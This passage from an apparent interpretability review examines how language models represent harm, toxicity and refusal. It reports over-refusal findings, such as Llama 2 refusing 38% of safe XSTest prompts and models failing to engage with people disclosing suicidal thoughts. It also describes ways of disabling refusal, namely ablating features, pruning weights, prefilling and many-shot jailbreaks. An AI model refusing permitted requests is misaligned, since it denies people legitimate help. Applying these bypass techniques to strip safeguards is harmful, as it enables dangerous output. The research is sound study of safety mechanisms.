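Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then took each model from before DPO and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their post-training activity levels. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so quieting those neurons doesn't explain most of the improvement.

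The rest came from slight changes in very many neurons. Those that promote toxicity became less active, and those that suppress it became more active. When Yang and colleagues copied over the changes in every neuron that had moved the model away from toxicity, roughly half of all MLP neurons, they reproduced at least 85% of the improvement in each model. This is partly to be expected, because they selected the neurons for having moved in the right direction. The toxic vectors again barely changed, which fits the claim that training leaves them in place. But the many small changes contradict the claim that training works mainly by making a few toxic neurons less active.

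Toxicity doesn't seem to be a single direction either. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) extracted toxic directions from different layers of GPT-2 and Qwen3. Some were nearly identical from one layer to the next, while others were much less alike. Directions from a middle layer could also make early and late layers favour toxic words. The paper concludes that toxicity occupies a subspace of several directions that the layers share.

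These experiments measure whether a model writes abuse when it continues a text, not how it represents harmful requests, so they don't show how toxicity relates to harmfulness. Few studies compare the two directly. *RepIt* (Siu, Henry et al., 2025) isolated directions for refusing particular kinds of request in five models. It reports that the toxicity direction was nearly at right angles to the others in two of the models and overlapped more with them in the larger ones. But most developers count a request for racist abuse as harmful, so this compares one category of harm with others rather than toxicity with harmfulness.

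*From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a failed search for a toxicity direction that used 274,000 toxic and benign phrases about minority groups. Removing the difference in means stopped the model from saying outright that it couldn't respond, but the model still didn't write toxic text. The direction may have captured part of how the model usually refuses and little of what makes a phrase toxic.

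A better test, which none of these studies ran, would compare polite and abusive versions of both harmful and harmless requests. If an abusive request for a cake recipe moved the activations as far along the harm direction as a polite request for bomb-making instructions, the direction would be detecting toxicity at least as much as harm.

### Alarming words

Researchers have done much more to separate harm from alarming vocabulary. The standard test is XSTest, a set of prompts that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including figures of speech ("kill time"), violence in video games, definitions of dangerous things and questions about historical events. Another 200 prompts are slightly edited versions of these that are unsafe.

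The original Llama 2, with its default system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. Their examples show that this can't be a simple failure to understand the prompt. When asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. When asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it declined to explain how to do so "whether in a video game or in real life". Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, although the wording of the requests was the same.

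Those models are old, but the effect of single words persists in recent ones. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, appended an unrelated harm word to requests that eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate chat, one of the models could usually identify the added word as out of place.

This experiment doesn't fully separate words from meaning, because a stray "bomb" at the end of a request could change what the user seems to want. In a related test on harmless prompts, nearly all of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request. In a second, better-controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that had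 little influence changed them by at most 2 points. So wording affects refusal even when the request stays the same, although the models still refused in most cases.

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether different alarming words have the same effect inside the model. They combined 96 prompts with 24 harm words and paired each harm word with a neutral word of similar length. For each combination of prompt $p$ and word $w$, they subtracted the activation with the neutral word from the activation with the harm word, and split the difference into parts:

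$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the part common to every combination, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word, and $I_{pw}$ is what remains. At the word's position, 70 to 88% of the difference was specific to the word. Just before the reply, the common part was twice as large as the word-specific part, and 21 of the 24 words pushed the activation in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.96 to $\mu$. Some similarity is likely by chance, because activations vary along few dimensions at that point. Adding the common direction caused refusals in all eight models, and subtracting it removed some refusals. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

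This is further evidence that models begin with separate representations and combine them before refusing. But the common direction is an imperfect measure of danger. When Zhang and colleagues used it to score more than 70,000 words in Qwen3.5-4B, sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, above weapon and hacking words. In this model, offensive vocabulary pushes towards refusal more strongly than dangerous vocabulary does, which is some evidence that toxicity affects refusal directly, rather than through a judgment about dangerous consequences.

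A word's score also depended on the surrounding text. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words when the researchers added it to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, but higher than 70% when they added it to prompts the model almost always answered. Across the whole vocabulary, the rankings from the two sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.32, so a fixed list of forbidden words can't explain the model's behaviour.

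### Dangerous topics with harmless aims

A question about how to kill a Python process contains an alarming word but isn't about anything dangerous. A harder case is a request about something that is dangerous, such as malware, from someone with a legitimate reason to ask.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether AI agents accept requests that keep a harmful topic and the general form of a request but change the user's goal to something like fact-checking or protecting people. Six models accepted at least 99.7% of these requests, so the topic alone wasn't enough to make them refuse. Mistral-7B accepted only 33.4%. In a related experiment, changing the requested operation affected acceptance more than changing the topic or the level of detail. However, the changes also altered the wording, so some of the effect could come from vocabulary.

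Models can respond to the goal of a request even if a harm direction mostly follows the request's topic. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. In five models, Schwarz computed a difference-in-means harm direction from the usual AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and set a cutoff meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

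On the main set of 70 pairs, the direction flagged 94 to 100% of the harmful requests, but also 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. It flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, probably because most of those prompts only sound dangerous, whereas Schwarz's harmless requests have a dangerous subject and the direction responds strongly to subject matter. XSTest can therefore be misleading as the only check on a harm direction. Its results also depend on how one builds the probe, since Wang and colleagues found that probes misclassify many of the same safe prompts.

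The direction still contained some information about harm. It scored the harmful request in a pair higher 83 to 93% of the time. Across all the requests, its AUC was 0.70 to 0.86, while text-only classifiers trained on the same broad data had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, little better than guessing. The activations must therefore encode something that helps separate harmful from legitimate requests and that those classifiers missed.

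Training a probe on the matched pairs raised its AUC to at least 0.98. But a text classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, and Schwarz found no reliable gain from adding activations to it, so the probe's score doesn't establish that the model represents harm separately from topic. Pairs that language models write to a fixed recipe may differ in easily learned phrases, such as those that signal legitimate work.

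Schwarz got a stronger result with a direction computed without the pairs, using about 3,000 other requests in 43 categories and correcting for variation in activations unrelated to harm. In each of three models, this direction gave the harmful request the higher score in all 70 pairs. Developers had altered two of those models to reduce refusals, so the distinction doesn't seem to depend on a working refusal mechanism. However, with a cutoff chosen using the other requests, the direction flagged 13 to 26% of the harmless requests in the main set as harmful, and it missed 9 to 44% of the harmful requests in the remaining sets.

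### What over-refusal shows about harm

A model may refuse a harmless request because it represents the request as harmful, or it may represent the request correctly and refuse for another reason. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that the activations of wrongly refused prompts are closer to those of malicious prompts than the activations of ordinary prompts are. This result fits either explanation, because wrongly refused prompts share words and topics with malicious ones, which could make their activations similar even if the model represents them as harmless.

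*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied requests in which the task is harmless but the text it applies to is not, such as translating a question about making chlorine gas. In Llama-3.1-8B, these requests clustered by task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, whether or not the model refused them. The wrongly refused ones didn't cluster with harmful requests. Removing the direction for refusing harmful requests reduced wrongful refusals less than justified ones.

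This supports the second explanation, since the model represents these requests much like others of the same type and still refuses them. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that wrongly refused requests resemble harmless ones at the last instruction token. But the clusters could form because each task has its own standard wording. Maskey and colleagues could distinguish wrongful from justified refusals perfectly from the first layer, and they acknowledge this may reflect differences in vocabulary and source.

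They also report a cosine of 0.41 between the directions for wrongful and justified refusals, which they describe as a partial overlap, but the true overlap may be smaller. Both directions are computed by subtracting the same average of answered harmless requests, which inflates their similarity, and near the start of the reply in this model, unrelated directions can reach 0.51 by chance. Joad and colleagues' much lower figure of about 0.10 in Gemma also suggests a smaller overlap. If the usual refusal direction mostly represents harm, a wrongful refusal needn't involve much of it.

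### Moral wrongness

Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral content in general. The moral directions came from three datasets of short stories, fables and everyday statements. For each dataset, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation on neutral text from the average on text with moral content. In an illustrative pair, the moral text has a woman returning extra change to a cashier, and the neutral text has a woman counting her change. The three directions differ enough to span three dimensions, and together they form what the paper calls the moral subspace.

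The returned change shows that this subspace can separate good acts from neutral ones, so it isn't specific to wrongness. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also computed a moral-judgment direction, the difference between activations just before the model approves of something and just before it disapproves.

Reblitz-Richardson used the published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B to follow the moral subspace as it formed. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, its cosine similarity with the subspace at the end of pretraining was already 0.87, and it rose to 0.999. The first stage of chatbot training rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and it then stayed the same. The refusal direction, however, forms mostly after pretraining, and its cosine similarity with its precursor is only 0.155. Estimation error can't explain the low similarity, because repeated estimates of each direction agreed almost perfectly.

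A model could still use its older moral representations when it decides whether to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with the same method as for the harm direction, patching, which copies part of the model's internal state between similar requests, such as planning to embezzle an employer's funds and planning to manage them honestly. Copying everything that feeds the decision from one request to the other shifts the model along its refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part that lies within a set of $k$ moral directions and measured how much of the shift remained:

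$$R(k) = \frac{\text{shift from copying only the part within } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{shift from copying everything}}$$

The same calculation for the moral-judgment direction provides a comparison.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the shift in refusal | Share of the shift in moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

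Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. So around three-quarters of what drives refusal in this test lies outside the moral subspace. Random directions had almost no effect. The copied directions changed moral judgment, which means they carried usable moral information, so the small effect on refusal wasn't just a failure of the method.

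Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a perception of harm and hardly at all on broader moral content. The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the results support. The harm direction accounts for 33% of the shift in refusal, which is more than all 16 moral directions combined but leaves two-thirds unexplained. Even if the harm and moral directions didn't overlap and their effects added up, they would account for only 57%. They do overlap, so at least 43% of the shift comes from something else, which the experiment doesn't identify. Vocabulary and subject matter are obvious candidates.

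The difference between refusal and moral judgment is also uncertain, because the test used only 42 pairs. For a similar comparison using the three-dimensional moral subspace, the confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The size of the difference also depends on the layer. The table shows layer 16, but the gap was much smaller at layer 12, where the moral directions reproduced 43% of the shift in refusal and 53% of the shift in moral judgment. The test also measured movement along a refusal direction, not actual refusals. OLMo is a poor model for studying actual refusals because it refused at most about 17% of requests, even at the most harmful level of a graded series.

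The results differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the shift in refusal and 79% of the shift in moral judgment. The harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the shift in refusal. Llama's refusals therefore appear to depend on a broad range of moral content. Qwen2.5-7B's results fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a clear answer.

The models also differed in a separate experiment. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on 48 moral questions from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions left it at about 75%. The equivalent removals in OLMo and Qwen had no clear effect on moral judgment. However, removing OLMo's moral-judgment direction raised its refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while removing five random directions had no effect. Moral judgment may affect whether OLMo refuses, or the removed direction may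 just be close to the refusal mechanism.

The patching test also never varies wrongness while holding harm fixed, since embezzling money is both harmful and wrong. Comparing requests for help breaking a promise to a friend with requests for help keeping one would come closer to isolating wrongness. If Llama's refusal direction responded to that difference and OLMo's didn't, that would be much better evidence that the two models refuse for different reasons.

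## Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing

A harm or refusal direction may blend several signals, such as a dangerous topic, an alarming word and the start of an apology. Steering and ablation treat the blend as a unit, so they can't show what is in it. A sparse autoencoder can take it apart, because it rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of feature directions $\phi_i$ with strengths $f_i$. If $\hat{h}$ is the rewritten activation, a common version of the training minimizes

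$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_0$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes the number of active features. Averaging the features over harmful and harmless prompts gives an approximate breakdown of the difference in means:

$$r \approx \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right)\phi_i$$

The same $r$ could come from one feature or from a hundred. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down a small model's refusal direction into features for hedging, official-sounding deference, politeness, the first person and apology. The causal effect comes from only one of them, which writes the opening token of a refusal. The study compared refusals with wrong answers, so it was unlikely to find harm features, but Joad and colleagues also found style features alongside their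 shared core of refusal features.

In 2024, Anthropic announced that it had identified how its commercial model Claude Sonnet represents millions of concepts. The catalogue included safety-relevant features, such as ones for code backdoors and biological weapons. But a catalogue doesn't show how features affect one another. The features for these two topics might both activate a general feature for harmful requests, or each might lead to refusal separately.

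### How attribution graphs trace influence

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. For each prompt, they kept the attention patterns that the original model had computed. With those fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

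$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of the paths from it to the target feature. An attribution graph shows features as nodes and these influences as arrows, traced backwards from a word in the reply. Lindsey and colleagues removed the weak nodes and arrows and grouped related features by hand. The graph also contains error nodes, which stand for the difference between the substitute and the original and have no interpretation.

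For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to features that promote "Austin". The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by changing features in the original. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento".

### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

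Haiku would write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it refused to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Each product is an ordinary household cleaner, so Haiku had to infer the danger from the combination.

In the graph, features for the words "bleach", "ammonia" and "clean" activated features for the danger of mixing these chemicals. The danger features activated features for harmful requests, which activated refusal features, which promoted "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals. Features for warning the user had a path to the reply too, but the refusal features inhibited them. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed parts of this circuit in the original model:

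| Features suppressed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful requests | A public safety warning instead of an advertisement |
| Conversation between a user and an assistant | An immediate warning instead of a refusal |

When the researchers suppressed the harmful-request features, Haiku no longer refused, but its information about the danger still shaped its reply. The specific danger and the general category of harmful requests therefore seem to have separate representations, and the specific one can affect the reply without going through the general one. However, this evidence comes from a single prompt, and the researchers set the features to negative multiples of their normal values, which is a stronger change than switching them off.

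Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how strongly features are connected across prompts, not just within a single prompt. The features that activated a general harmful-request feature often represented particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, and were active in ordinary text as well as in conversations. The general features responded to many kinds of harmful request and activated refusal features in later layers. This would explain why Park and colleagues' category residuals usually moved later activations towards general harm.

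In the general stage, several dozen features consistently had a strong influence on refusals across attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. The features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the mechanism is more complicated than one linear classifier.

Another of their experiments separates a dangerous topic from a harmful request. One prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words, and Haiku spelled it out before refusing. Strongly activating a bomb-making feature at that point activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features for the word "bomb" in general contexts raised the probability of an immediate refusal to at most 6%. In this case, the harmful-request features seem to have responded more to what the user wanted than to the topic.

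Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to general harmful-request features. Part of their evidence is that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weak evidence, because a dictionary trained on text with few refusals could miss refusal features that the model has. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that OLMo's refusal direction forms mostly after pretraining supports the suggestion more directly.

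The researchers got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The graphs show that Haiku sometimes connects specific harms to refusal through a general stage, but not how often.

If refusal has a general stage, messages that aren't harmful requests might also trigger it. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave models social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21 to 28% of them and Llama-3.1-8B with 10 to 19%. Goel and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful requests that didn't involve suicide or self-harm, and found that it helped predict these refusals and contributed to them. Removing it made the models engage more often but didn't reliably make their replies safer. Refusing people in distress therefore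 seems to share a mechanism with refusing harmful requests, even though the two situations call for very different replies.

### Whether harm features lead to refusal in open models

Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for early features that strengthen the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B. In their forum post, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (2025), they take $R$, the component of a layer-15 activation along the refusal direction, and estimate how much it would change if they added feature $i$ at layer 5:

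$$\mathrm{RG}_i = \phi_i \cdot \nabla_h R$$

They wrote three requests that the model answers but that could sound suspicious: a strategy for hugging a person, a laboratory test of a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to transfer money. Features for sexual content, infectious disease and scams scored high on the matching requests, and adding them made the model refuse for a matching reason. Adding the disease feature, for example, made the model cite the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen. On the hugging request, features for social gestures and farewells had strongly negative scores, so they should make refusal less likely.

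This suggests that several specific features can contribute to one refusal direction. But the researchers wrote the requests to be borderline, and one of them doubted in the comments that the method would find features this interpretable for other requests.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the order of harm and refusal more systematically in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took the ten features closest to the refusal direction at each layer, then kept the 20 across all layers that contributed most to "I" as the first word of the reply. Reversing the sign of these features, and in Gemma also tripling their strength, made the models answer harmful requests.

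Yeo and colleagues then selected features separately for seven of the CatQA categories. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets. Suppressing these common features produced more harmful answers than suppressing the remaining features, even when the remaining ones came from the same category as the request. The researchers therefore call the common features refusal features and the others harm features.

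To test whether the harm features drive the refusal features, they suppressed the harm features and measured the effect on the strength of the refusal features, $A(F_R)$:

$$\Delta = \frac{A(F_R) - A(F_R \mid \text{harm features suppressed})}{A(F_R)}$$

For comparison, they also suppressed random sets with 100 times as many features:

| Model and features suppressed | Fall in refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
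|---|---|---|
| Gemma, harm | 48% | 0.71 |
| Gemma, random | 5% | 0.06 |
| Llama, harm | 51% | 0.37 |
| Llama, random | 19% | 0.04 |

The effect is large, but part of it may not involve a circuit. Yeo and colleagues selected the harm features for their similarity to the refusal direction, so suppressing them also pushes the activation directly away from refusal. Random features don't have this similarity, so a better control would use features that are just as close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm.

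The labeling method would also classify a feature that represented harm in general as a refusal feature, because it would respond to all seven categories. Haiku's harmful-request features would probably be classified the same way. The experiment therefore supports a sequence from category-specific features to common ones, but it can't show whether the common features represent harm, refusal or both.

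In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) used separate criteria to select harm and refusal features in two small Qwen3.5 base models. The harm features supported the opening of the model's own harmful reply, while the refusal features were more active in refusals than in neutral or harmful replies. The two sets shared no features in one model and 0.04% in the other. This low overlap is partly due to the selection method, because the refusal criterion penalizes features that are active in harmful replies.

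The effects of changing the features are better evidence that the harm and refusal features differ. Suppressing the harm features reduced harmful replies, but often led to harmless text instead of a refusal. Strengthening the refusal features produced more refusals but left many harmful replies in place. Making both changes cut harmful replies to disguised requests in the larger model from 90% to 26% and raised refusals from 4% to 64%. However, these harm features help the model write harmful text, and recognising a harmful request may involve different representations.

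### How many features refusal depends on

Strengthening a single feature can increase refusals. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose a feature that was active while Qwen3-4B processed a refusal to help with hacking. Adding it raised refusals of the unsafe prompts in XSTest from 69% to 95%, but it also raised refusals of the safe prompts from 3% to 52%. The feature evidently promotes refusal without distinguishing well between harmful and harmless requests. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that strengthening refusal features made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but worse at ordinary tasks.

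Stopping refusals can involve far more features. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched for sets of features whose removal would make Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B answer harmful requests. For each of 861 prompts, they started with the features closest to the refusal direction, then dropped those whose removal had little effect on the probability of "I". Across all prompts, the search selected 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Removing these features produced harmful answers to 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

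Each prompt had its own set of features, so the totals also reflect how much the sets differ between prompts. The search could also consider up to 200 features per layer in Gemma, whereas in Llama even ten per layer could make the replies nonsensical. The totals therefore don't mean that Gemma's refusals are 23 times as complicated as Llama's.

Many of the selected features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, weren't active on the prompts for which the search had chosen them. Removing all the selected features led to harmful answers on about 280 prompts in Gemma and about 600 in Llama. When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features in place and removed only the rest, those numbers fell to 103 and 372. Some features apparently become active only after others are removed, and then help restore the refusal. Removing one feature at a time would not reveal these backups.

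The backup features may carry information about harm as well as refusal. Prakash and colleagues strengthened some of them in Gemma while asking it about harmless activities. After a small increase, the model described meditation as potentially harmful, and after a larger one it called meditation illegal and refused to answer.

### Why counting features doesn't count concepts

Labels are an unreliable guide to what features represent. In the search by Prakash and colleagues, a language model labeled each feature from examples of text that activates it, and most of the selected features had labels about programming or punctuation. The researchers also sorted Llama's features by the types of harmful prompt that activated them, and many responded to several types. When three people assigned types to a sample of these features using the features' labels and top examples, their majority answers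 matched this sorting only 13% of the time.

Feature dictionaries also reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, and the part they miss may include information about harm. Yeo and colleagues used dictionaries built from models without chat training. They checked that these dictionaries still worked on the chat versions, but features that form during safety training could be missing or mixed with others.

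A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still give the wrong number of harm concepts. Suppose a model has one harm direction $g$ and 11 topic directions $t_c$, all of equal length and at right angles to one another. A harmless request about topic $c$ gives the activation $t_c$, and a harmful one gives $g + t_c$. A dictionary with 12 entries can store $g$ and the 11 topics, which requires two active features for each harmful request. A dictionary with 22 entries can store $t_c$ and $g + t_c$ separately for every topic, so each request needs only one active feature. Training penalizes active features, so it favours the second arrangement when the dictionary has enough entries.

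The larger dictionary then splits the concept into 11 features for specific harms, with none for harm in general, although the model has a single harm direction. A dictionary can also make the opposite error by merging two harms that the model represents separately. If the two harms nearly always occur together in the dictionary's training text, using one feature for both can incur a smaller penalty than using two.

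Splitting may already affect real dictionaries. He and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the same model. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less consistently, and they suggest that splitting may be one reason. Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that only about 30% of features overlap between training runs with different random starting points.

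Comparing the directions of split features can reveal what they share. In the example with 22 entries, any two harm features have a cosine of

$$\frac{(g + t_c)\cdot(g + t_d)}{\|g + t_c\|\,\|g + t_d\|} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{2\|g\|^2} = 0.5$$

while the harmless topic features have a cosine of 0 with one another. The shared harm direction is still there, but a list of features and labels would not show it.

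## Weight pruning and weight subspaces

Researchers can also look for a shared mechanism by deleting some of a model's weights and seeing which behaviours disappear together. If the same deletions stop a model from writing malware, slurs and instructions for violence, all three depend on shared weights.

In an early study of this kind, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the weights behind safe behaviour make up less than 3% of a model. Deleting the weights behind refusal jailbreaks the model. Orgad and colleagues adapted the method to find the weights that help a model write harmful replies instead.

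### Selecting the weights

The researchers first needed harmful replies, which safety-trained models rarely write. They disabled each model's refusals with the 2024 pruning method and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. They then gave every weight its importance score, $I(W)$. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a harmful reply changes by roughly

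$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(W) \approx -W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = -I(W)$$

Deleting a weight with a strongly negative score therefore raises the loss and makes the harmful reply less likely. Wei, Huang and colleagues used the absolute value of the score, which mixes weights that promote a reply with weights that suppress it. The sign separates them, and deleting weights with strongly positive scores makes a model more harmful. The score is estimated for one weight at a time, so it can miss weights that compensate for each other's removal.

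Many weights that help a model write instructions for a bomb also help it write instructions for a bookshelf. To spare these, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and deleted only the difference between the two sets:

$$S = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{ordinary}}(p)$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the fractions of top-scoring weights in each set. The deleted weights were about 0.0005% of the total, or roughly 40,000 out of eight billion. In a talk on the work, Orgad (2026) said that this usually meant deleting 100 or fewer of the roughly 16 million weights in each matrix.

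The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, with 150 new requests in five categories. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, giving low scores both to refusals and to replies too vague to be useful. The researchers attacked the models in several ways, because the models would mostly have refused ordinary requests with or without the deletions.

The deletions greatly reduced harmful replies under most attacks. A role-play jailbreak in ten languages lost more than 99% of its effect in all three models. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The deletions were less effective in Llama when the prompt contained many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With 256 examples, Llama's score fell from 0.43 to 0.24, and with 16 examples the pruned model was no safer than the original.

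The strongest attack combined deleting the refusal weights with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and the model continues. Under this attack, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so the pruned model kept about half of its harmfulness. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. On AdvBench requests held back from the pruning, the same attack lost 92 to 97% of its effect. The AdvBench figures are the best results over many settings, which explains part of the gap, but the pruning may also work better on requests like those used to choose which weights to prune.

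### Whether one category's weights serve the others

Orgad and colleagues then chose weights using requests from one category of harm and tested the model on another. They removed requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data, and checked the results by hand. They skipped some pairs of categories because fewer than 50 requests were left for choosing weights.

In every pair of harm categories tested, deleting the weights for one category substantially reduced harmful replies in the other. Deleting the weights for malware, for example, also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. This is some of the best evidence that different kinds of harmful output share a mechanism, because the model loses abilities the deletions did not target.

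The size of the transfer is harder to interpret. It looked strongest in Qwen2.5-14B, and Orgad explained in the talk that this model answered harmful requests with gibberish, which scores zero. Qwen2.5-32B stayed more coherent, so it scored slightly higher. A model that answers two very different requests with a string of repeated letters has lost something it needs for both replies. The lost part could be specific to harm, or it could be a step in answering any request the model would normally refuse.

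The sets of weights for different categories also overlapped. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of shared weights divided by the number in either set:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The weights for two categories of harm consistently overlapped more with each other than either set did with the weights for answering trivia questions. Some of this overlap may come from a shared format, because harmful replies are often long sets of instructions, while a trivia answer is a few words. Subtracting the weights for ordinary instructions reduces this problem, but long guides to harmless activities would still be a better comparison than trivia.

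The researchers also tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way. As a model's trivia score fell, its ability to write harmful replies fell roughly in proportion, so the method doesn't isolate every ability it targets. But factual recall is about as broad an ability as they could have chosen, and harmful instructions need facts. Deleting a narrower ability, such as writing recipes, would better test whether harm is unusually separable. Orgad accepted in the talk that other abilities might be just as separable.

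In another control, the researchers left the top-ranked weights in place and deleted an equal number from just below them. Harmful replies still fell, but by less than when the top-ranked weights were deleted, especially in the Qwen models and under the stronger attack. Harmful generation therefore depends on more than the top-ranked weights, and two sets with no weights in common can support the same behaviour. The top-ranked weights also do not account for every kind of bad behaviour, since deleting them only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment.

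### Writing harmful text and recognising it

A model that can no longer write malware might still know that malware is harmful. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking pruned models to classify requests as harmful or harmless and to explain what was wrong with the harmful ones. Without prefilling, the pruned models refused nearly all the requests for an explanation, so the figures below come from tests that supplied the start of the reply:

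| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The ability to write harmful replies nearly vanished, while the other abilities mostly survived. However, after the deletions, Llama classified about a third of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

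After deleting the weights for harmful replies, the models still refused, and after deleting the weights behind refusal, they still wrote harmful replies fluently. But deleting refusal weights also made Qwen worse at recognizing harmful requests. It classified only 63% of them as harmful after a small deletion, and only 18% after a much larger one using the 2024 method. It also gave wrong explanations. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it answered that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. This loss of recognition fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' claim that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, although the larger deletion may just have done more general damage.

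The researchers couldn't delete Llama's ability to detect harm without destroying its general language ability. They found a deletion that made Qwen answer "no" to almost every question about whether a request was harmful. They count this as a loss of detection, but the model may only have lost the ability to answer "yes" to that question. Rewording the question so that "no" means the request is harmful would help distinguish the two.

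The weight sets for writing, refusing, explaining and detecting had Jaccard indices below 0.033, and Orgad and colleagues describe them as largely disjoint. At 0.033, two sets of equal size would share about 6% of their weights. That sounds negligible, but for two random sets that each contain a fraction $s = 0.000005$ of a model's weights, the expected index is only about

$$J \approx \frac{s^2}{2s} = \frac{s}{2} = 0.0000025$$

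An index of 0.03 would be some ten thousand times higher than the overlap between random sets. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, since any measure of importance will tend to favour the same large weights. Still, the changes in behaviour are better evidence than the small overlaps that these abilities are separate.

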